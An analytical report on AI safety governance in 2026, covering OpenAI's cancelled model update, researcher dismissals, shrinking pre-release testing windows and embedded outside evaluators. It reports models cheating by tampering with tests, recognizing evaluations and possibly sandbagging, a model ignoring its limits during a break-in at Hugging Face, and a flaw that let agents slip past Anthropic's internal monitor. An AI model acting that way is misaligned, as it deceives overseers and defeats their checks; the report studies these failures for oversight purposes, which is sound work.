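The cancelled launch is better evidence of staff influence than the delay to Astra. The reasons Jain gave were about the model's behavior, not a capability threshold, so someone had to judge that the results were bad enough to cancel. Her responsibilities include safety testing, and she explained the decision publicly. Management probably either found her teams' results persuasive or had agreed beforehand to respect them.

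It is unclear who made the decision. Jain may have recommended the cancellation, or she may only have been the right person to explain a choice Altman had already made. The SAG or the SSC may also have been involved. Paul Christiano had joined the SSC less than three weeks before, but nothing links him to the decision.

The cancellation was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and customers could keep using it. Cancelling Astra itself would have meant giving up a new generation rather than an update that improved on an existing one.

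Outsiders welcomed the decision but not how OpenAI made it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how companies make such decisions. In the same piece, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, found it odd that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with unreliable brakes. He added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

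OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it that day. The company may have been about to announce it anyway. If not, the clearest sign of its safety staff's influence that year could easily have stayed private, and other signs may have stayed private too.

### The preparedness team and the head of safety systems

While OpenAI was slowing down its models, it was reorganising the people who assess them. According to the disputed *Financial Times* report, it disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July as it streamlined before a stock market flotation.

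OpenAI says the team still exists, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. Constantin, who covered the dispute for The Next Web, noted that the two accounts partly agree, since the *Financial Times* had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether this is still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

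Whether anyone is looking at all the risks together matters more than the name. Constantin's original article argued that no single team still did this. If so, that would be a loss, because the Hugging Face incident involved both hacking skills and a model that ignored its limits, and OpenAI itself concluded that recognising such behavior can require people from several specialist teams. The SAG would also have to put together a full picture from separate sources.

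On the other hand, an executive responsible for all three subjects could bring them together herself, and might carry more weight with management than a separate team did. The GPT-6.1 decision partly supports this view. But the arrangement would depend heavily on one person, and Jain's predecessor had only just left. Not For Private Gain lists his departure as a warning sign, without giving a reason for it. He announced it days before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the reason, although he may have known about the earlier problems.

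A new head of safety systems has to build trust with management from scratch. In models of repeated delegation, an adviser's influence depends on a shared history, and there is no obvious way to pass that history on to a successor. Management seems to have begun listening to Jain quickly, but she took over when it was unusually ready to listen.

### The October dismissals

The three researchers OpenAI fired around October 1 had all worked on problems that the incident made urgent. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and studied how to detect misaligned models. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

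In their letter to the SSC and the SAG, Korbak and colleagues answer several accusations but don't give OpenAI's reasons for firing them. They deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni also defend their dealings with outside organisations. According to the letter, Korbak followed OpenAI's existing policies while the company was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable, and says he kept his managers informed and believed senior people supported him.

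Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

This is only the researchers' side, and they have an interest in presenting their conduct well. If any of them did share confidential information without permission, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to fire them, separate from any safety concerns they raised. A company whose models can break into well-defended computers also has good reason to be strict about secrets.

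But the dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. The researchers argue that conduct the company considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next, so their former colleagues now have to guess what is allowed. An employee who isn't sure whether she may talk to METR, or to a director, will probably keep quiet. The letter also mentions a rumor that a memo for the board had been shared, an accusation that the researchers say OpenAI never put to them. Rumors like that could make employees wary of contacting the directors who are supposed to oversee safety.

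The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its promise to accept embedded evaluators. The first request would be easy to grant and would help even if OpenAI stood by its decision to fire the researchers.

### How a committee can gain power and learn less

None of this changed the SSC's formal authority to halt a release, but its authority in practice depends partly on employees telling it about problems in time.

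Suppose five employees notice a serious flaw in a model, and the SSC will halt the release if any of them reports it. If each has an independent 50% chance of speaking up, the committee hears about the flaw 97% of the time. If one becomes frightened and her chance falls to 10%, the committee still hears about it 94% of the time. But if all five become frightened and each person's chance falls to 10%, that figure drops to 41%. The committee then misses more than half of the flaws it would have acted on, even though its formal powers haven't changed.

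A committee can cope with a few timid employees as long as others see the same problem and say so, but a public dismissal can silence everyone at once.

More formal power could even make the problem worse. Managers lose little if an employee complains to a committee that can only give advice. If the committee can stop a launch, the same complaint might set them back months, so they have more reason to care about who talks to it. There is no evidence that this was why OpenAI fired the three researchers, but the SSC can't assume that its right to halt releases will make people more willing to talk to it.

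The warnings in May and June didn't reach the right people because nobody had clear responsibility for passing them on. Fear wasn't the cause, since by the researchers' own account, employees could disagree openly at OpenAI until the week of the firings. OpenAI's new escalation rules should help, but they will help less if employees start to think that reporting a problem is risky. It is hard to make people admit to a concern by rule, even if they know where to send it.

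Automatic monitoring could make up for some of this, because it doesn't depend on anyone's courage. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The researchers warn that this is becoming less reliable and quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had been investigating why reading the reasoning had become harder in models like Astra. If the trend continues, the monitors will raise fewer alerts, and the 30-minute rule will stop fewer runs even if nobody weakens it.

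Employees also have some power as a group. At OpenAI, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. "Pacing" means slowing development when safeguards need time to catch up, and the letter credits Wang with coining the term. OpenAI used it in the title of its August 18 announcement, about six weeks before firing her. Signing a petition is much safer than giving a private warning, because a company can't easily dismiss 394 people. But a petition is less useful to the SSC, which needs to know what is wrong with a particular model before its release, and only a few employees may be able to tell it that.

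## Has testing before release become shorter?

Testing at OpenAI became much shorter between 2023 and 2024. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but OpenAI's staff fitted their main tests for catastrophic risks into one week before launching GPT-4o in May 2024. Publicly known testing periods since then have mostly been one or two weeks, with no clear trend. There are too few figures for 2026 to show whether testing periods have become longer again.

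Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because its employees have talked to journalists and METR has published dates for some of its work there. For Google and xAI, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' safety documents and their publication dates.

### The week before GPT-4o

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of them said "We basically failed at the process" and recalled that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

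A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a week. He said this was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

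The two sides agree on how long the tests took but not on whether that was enough. The representative was in a better position to know whether the tests were complete, but he was defending his own team's work. The three critics could see that the launch plans came first, but this doesn't show that anyone missed a danger. Employees had expected the model to pass anyway.

The fallback plan probably helped the safety staff. After a bad result, OpenAI could still have launched on time with a worse product, so management would have found an objection easier to accept. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to analyze the results. That weakened the SAG, whose influence depends on knowing the evidence better than management does.

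The tests that took a week were also only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes work by more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They tested various unfinished versions of the model from early March, about two months before the launch, until late June.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the *Post* that the company hadn't cut corners and had committed to allowing more time in future. The commitment amounts to compensating the safety staff with future influence, as in the models of repeated delegation.

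### Days instead of months

Nine months later, the *Financial Times* published a report that cast doubt on the promise. Eight people, either OpenAI employees or outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper compared six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for a new model, o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week and that one called this "reckless". Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same eight people.

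Outside testers know how long they had the model, but not how long OpenAI's own staff worked on it beforehand. Employees could see more of the process. The published summaries don't separate outside testers from employees, so "days" may describe all of the testing or only the part that outsiders did.

Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central. They would have missed them if they had stopped after a week. But o3 didn't necessarily need two months of testing, because a danger is easier to find once testers know what to look for and have a test for it.

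The newspaper's sources had two other complaints, which more testing time alone wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning models, which means training them further in a dangerous subject to see how capable they could become. It had done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

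OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that testing had become shorter.

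### METR's own dates

METR's evidence is more precise because METR speaks under its own name and knows when it received each model. METR said at the time that it got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, METR spent 15 days working on earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR's testing window is the best documented, and for o3 it was longer than "days" suggests but far shorter than six months.

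METR said it tested OpenAI's models in "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple software to run the models as AI agents, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Rushed tests like this tend to make a model look less capable than it is, which makes a release easier to justify.

METR's most detailed account is about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. The evaluation took two weeks, but METR spent only part of that time on the final version:

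- On November 4, it received an early checkpoint.
- On November 7, it received another checkpoint.
- On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and that METR should ideally run the tests again.
- On November 14, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected most of the results in its report after the warning about the bug. It therefore had about two days to produce results for the preliminary version, and five more before it published the final report on November 19. The early access was useful because METR had used it to look for broken tasks, but the evaluation was more hurried than "two weeks" suggests.

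### The testing windows on record

The table combines these figures with those for later models. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) each describe an outside tester's access but not how long it lasted. Blank cells mark missing information.

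| Model and release | Developer | Who tested | How long | Was it the released version? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | | Six months | | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | More than 100 outside red-teamers | About two months before release, and over a month after | Not at first | OpenAI |
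| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI | METR | One week | No | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI | Employees and outside testers | Days, sometimes less than a week | | City AM |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI | METR | 15 days | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | METR and others | | | Transformer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI | METR | Two weeks | For part of the time | METR |
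| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | METR | | Yes | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | UK AISI | "Limited" | | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic | METR | | | METR |

The table supports a large fall in testing time at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, but not a steady one. The drop came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a year before the *Financial Times* wrote about it. METR's testing windows in 2025 were all at least as long as the week OpenAI's staff had in 2024, and the last was twice as long.

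Testing time also probably fell by less than "six months to days" implies. The figure for GPT-4 seems to cover the whole testing period, while most of the later figures cover only one group's part of the testing. The fairest comparison may be with GPT-4o, whose red-teamers had two months before the launch, a third of GPT-4's six. No comparable total exists for o3.

There isn't enough evidence to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to allow more time, because the promise was about its internal process and the only exact figures since then are METR's. The *Financial Times* story suggests that at least some employees still felt rushed.

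### Why the number of days can mislead

#### Automation

OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to check whether the model had cheated, for example by tampering with a test. An AI monitor read 385 of the model's attempts and flagged 27, and staff found that 14 of those were real cheating. If reading one attempt took half an hour (an illustrative figure), one person would need nearly five weeks to read all 385, but less than two days to read the 27.

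The monitor missed 5% of a set of known cheating attempts by other models, but METR also found similar tools useful in earlier work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating and helping to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

Automation speeds up existing tests. It helps less with finding a new kind of danger, which apparently took two months with GPT-4. People also still have to decide what the results mean, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

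That model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, and relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend in AI to judge the model's abilities.

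With more time, METR could have written better tasks or closed some of the loopholes. But an extra week with the same tasks would mostly have produced more attempts with disputable results.

#### Earlier checkpoints

Access to an unfinished model lets testers start sooner, fix their own software and notice problems while the developer can still correct them. OpenAI says it gives outside evaluators early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer waited for the final version before giving testers access, it would have to delay the release or give them less time.

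Later training can change a model after outsiders have tested a checkpoint. OpenAI says its checkpoints are usually almost identical to the final versions, but outsiders can't verify this without testing both. In November 2025, the late discovery of a bug undid a week of work on a model that was already supposed to be final. Ideally, testers would get a long period with a checkpoint and then a few days with the final version to repeat their most important tests, but those few days are the easiest to lose when the launch date is fixed.

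#### More frequent and smaller releases

A model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing. METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so METR treated it as a small step along an existing trend. METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance over the following six months and judged that the risk would remain low even if they advanced unusually fast. The results of one evaluation could therefore help assess several later models.

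Such an assessment is valid only for a limited time, however, because small gains in capability add up. In its worst case, METR projected a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. By June, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was already 11.3 hours, although it had updated its tasks and the true figure could have been much higher. In the seven months between those two evaluations, OpenAI released at least GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and METR's list has no separate report on either. METR may have contributed to their system cards. If it didn't, some models got no testing time with METR at all, which would be the most important change and one that a table of testing windows would miss.

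Frequent releases also affect the safety body's bargaining position. If the next model is only weeks away, the safety body can ask for a problem to be fixed in the next model instead of asking to delay the current one. Management can easily agree to that, but the current model is still released with the problem.

#### Models that recognize tests

Longer testing is less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognize METR's tasks relatively easily. METR found no evidence that the model had deliberately performed badly, but couldn't be sure that such evidence would be visible.

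Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this wasn't yet distorting the results much. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed and thought there might be more.

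If a model behaves well in every test because it recognizes that it is being tested, six months of testing could produce more data but the same false reassurance as one week. Records of how employees use the model inside the company are harder for it to anticipate. Whether evaluators get these records depends more on what the developer lets them see than on how long they have to test.

### What other developers published

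Google and xAI have a weaker public record than OpenAI, partly because they have published less. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety documentation and added a short document the following month.

A company may finish its tests before launch and take weeks to write them up, so a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late. But until the company publishes, outsiders can't tell whether it tested carefully, and customers are already using the model. A company that publishes on release day must at least have some results by then. METR, for example, published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model launched, but published its evaluation of o3 on launch day.

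Google's documents remained thin after it began publishing them sooner. For Gemini 3 Pro, in late 2025, it gave only a brief overview. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted this with the 150 pages that Anthropic published for its own new model. He complained that Google often mentioned a test without giving the result, though he found that Anthropic had done the same in several places. In April 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release generally, ran to 245 pages. A longer document isn't necessarily better, but it gives critics more to check.

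OpenAI usually publishes a system card with each major model, but when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, it published a card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world at many dangerous tasks, and traces such omissions back to o3-pro in 2025.

The likely defence is that a Pro version is the same model with more computing power, running several lines of reasoning and choosing the best. If the ordinary model is safe even when someone builds such a system around it, the Pro version should be safe too. This argument is reasonable when the ordinary model is far below a danger threshold, but weaker when the model is close to one, because a modest improvement might push it over.

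In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks. That pace alone doesn't show how long the tests took. One team testing the models one after another would have had less than two weeks for each, but several teams could have worked in parallel, or tested the models' shared parts just once. METR now names xAI among the companies that have given it access to models, though its list of evaluations still includes no report on a model from xAI or Google.

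### Whether 2026 reversed the trend

The clearest improvement in 2026 was in what testers received. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas in early 2025 it had worked on earlier checkpoints. A broader change had begun with GPT-5, when OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than usual, according to Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive. Neither case shows that evaluators had more time.

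OpenAI also added tests at an earlier stage. Before employees could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass new alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted access. The older testing windows covered only the time before customers got a model, so they wouldn't capture this change. The earlier tests matter because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown.

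Astra is also the best evidence that delaying a release doesn't automatically give outside testers more time. OpenAI had announced a delay, but UK AISI, which studied how easily Astra could evade monitoring, still had "a limited amount of testing time", which reduced the depth of its analysis. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an AI agent, where evading a monitor would matter most. OpenAI had used the delay to change the model and its safeguards, and testers can't finish their work on a system that is still changing.

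Some of the longer assessments in 2026 took place outside the release schedule. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, weeks after the model's release. It also carried out two broader risk assessment exercises, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Evaluators with two or three months can investigate questions they couldn't in two weeks, but if their work isn't tied to a release, they may reach their conclusions too late to influence one.

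## How much do outside evaluators see, and does it affect releases?

Outside evaluators see far more of what happens inside AI companies than they did in 2024, when they mostly sent test questions to a model shortly before its release, or even after it. By November 2026, four organisations had agreed to work inside OpenAI, with access to unreleased models and training records. It is much harder to show that this access has changed any release, because the most thorough assessments weren't tied to a release and companies can still reject the findings.

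### From finished models to internal records

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released a text-only version. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Some groups may not have received both, since METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3.

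These testers could describe how a model behaved when they questioned it, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had rewarded in training, what employees used the model for, or whether anyone was monitoring it. OpenAI told the institute that it reported the testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which didn't commit it to publish or respond to any particular finding. METR also published its own reports.

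Testing of this kind continues. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

In early 2026, evaluators also began to get internal information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public facts about how it used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, then wrote a public version that included only the non-public facts the company had approved. Nothing in this process required companies to respond to METR's conclusions.

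*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning the finished model could not have revealed it.

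The second embedded assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The transcripts OpenAI had given them had limitations, and they had to ask for a fuller set. Working in OpenAI's offices made it easier to ask for material, but the company still decided what they saw.

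### Apollo's case for moving evaluators inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three limitations of testing only a model's final version. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while only employees are using the model. For example, a misaligned model might start running inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor. Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, a model may behave well because it recognizes the test.

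Apollo argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident. The example is a good one because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so there would have been no final version to test. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the attack either. The evaluator would have had to recognize the danger, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do, and then persuade someone to stop.

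The argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. For misuse by customers, the right version to test is the one they get, with its safeguards. Apollo, which would like to do more embedded work, is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this concern into four claims that a developer should be able to make:

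1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to during internal use.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

An outsider with only the finished model can check the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of what the model did for employees. Even with those logs, nobody can fully prove that something never happened, so the strength of the check on the third claim depends on how complete they are.

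### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. As a first step, it proposed that every frontier company take in independent evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

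Amodei's stated reason for this is that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues credit only Amodei with promising an ongoing arrangement. A temporary pilot at OpenAI therefore doesn't necessarily break Altman's promise, but restricting what the evaluators can see is harder to reconcile with it.

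"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because a company's employees don't all see the same things. A few days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which is more specific. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and direct contact with the board. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The forum also wants evaluators to have funding that would continue even if they wrote a critical report.

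### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). OpenAI wanted them to focus first on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

The evaluators described some of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these with the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Blank cells mark missing information.

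| Organisation | Length | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to subvert their developers, in training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, one on training and one on the other subjects |
| Goodfire | | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
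| METR | | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | |
| Transluce | Six weeks, from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | One report, without results on internal-only models |

METR has the most freedom to choose what to investigate. Within the chosen training run and the agreed limits, it can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

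Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that fails, it can approach the SSC directly.

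Apollo agreed to publish relevant information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The most awkward restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, though it has access to at least one. The main argument for embedded evaluation is that models can be dangerous before release. If Transluce found such a danger in a model that OpenAI never released, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report, although the SSC would because it receives the complete, unredacted findings.

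### Pledge and terms compared

The next table compares OpenAI's terms with the two pledges and the forum's conditions. Only the first row covers a promise Altman made himself.

| Subject | Pledged or recommended in September | OpenAI's terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Altman: "employee-like access" | Selected models, tests and records |
| Length | Anthropic: permanent | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, which expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
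| Publication | Anthropic: no editorial control by the company | Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Conversations with staff | Forum: candid one-on-one conversations | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't pre-approved |
| Payment | Forum: none that depends on the findings | None for Transluce |
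| Contact with the board | Forum: prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can take unresolved disputes to the SSC and gives it the full report |

OpenAI comes closest to the September standards on payment and contact with the board, at least for Transluce. It falls furthest short on access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI defended the arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

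Starting small is reasonable. METR and Redwood's investigation showed how many practical problems can arise in a few days, and an evaluator who overhears a conversation or glimpses a screen may learn valuable secrets. But the risk of leaks is a better reason for careful vetting than for narrow access. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a while after they finish. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely than an ordinary employee to take secrets to a rival.

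Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators: "They tell you what you’re missing." A list of approved contacts makes employees less likely to speak up, especially after the October dismissals, because anyone with a worry would have to be willing to discuss it with OpenAI's knowledge.

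Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and their planned investigations, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. But he concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's commitment. He was also troubled that OpenAI presented the terms as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, an agreement with the US government, without mentioning Altman's commitment. To him, this looked like an attempt to replace a strong promise with a weaker one.

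The critics are right about the access, but it is too early to tell whether OpenAI is retreating. The early-2027 assessment will be better evidence because Transluce expects broader and deeper access then. If OpenAI offers the same terms again, it will find it harder to call them a first step.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put in place

Anthropic made the broader pledge and has some record of letting outsiders publish uncomfortable findings. In November 2026, METR reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR, the report raised fears about how close companies are to AI that can build its successors without human help, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. But METR had begun a round of risk assessments in August, before Amodei's pledge, so it may well have produced this report without the pledge.

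The AI Evaluator Forum lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the company leaders who called for embedding evaluators, but Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses almost the same wording. Altman's pledge also went much further than the heavily qualified clause on outside evaluation in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At all three companies, leaders promised evaluators more in their September statements than the written policies provided for, and statements are easier to reinterpret later than written policies.

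### Why more access may not mean more influence

An evaluator changes a release only if they find a problem, someone with the power to act hears about it in time, and that person acts. Embedding evaluators mainly helps them find problems.

Suppose a tester with only the finished model finds 20% of serious flaws and always reports before the launch, while an embedded evaluator finds 60% but finishes before the launch only a quarter of the time. If management acts on every warning it gets in time, the first tester affects the release in 20% of cases where there is a serious flaw, and the embedded evaluator in only 15%. The embedded evaluator may still do more good overall, because the company can use late findings to fix flaws after the launch or avoid them in the next model.

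Much of the best work by outside evaluators so far has been separate from release decisions. METR deliberately separated its Frontier Risk Report from releases. The pilot at Anthropic tested a monitoring system that the company could repair without delaying a model, and the investigation at OpenAI began after the harm had happened. No model had to pass any of these evaluations before launch, so a lack of delays wouldn't show that companies had ignored the evaluators.

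Anthropic's pause on releases in November 2026 may be an exception. METR published its report on AI-driven research early that month, a few weeks before the pause, and the report may have changed the company's plans. But Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and Anthropic presumably knew how fast its own research was going before METR published.

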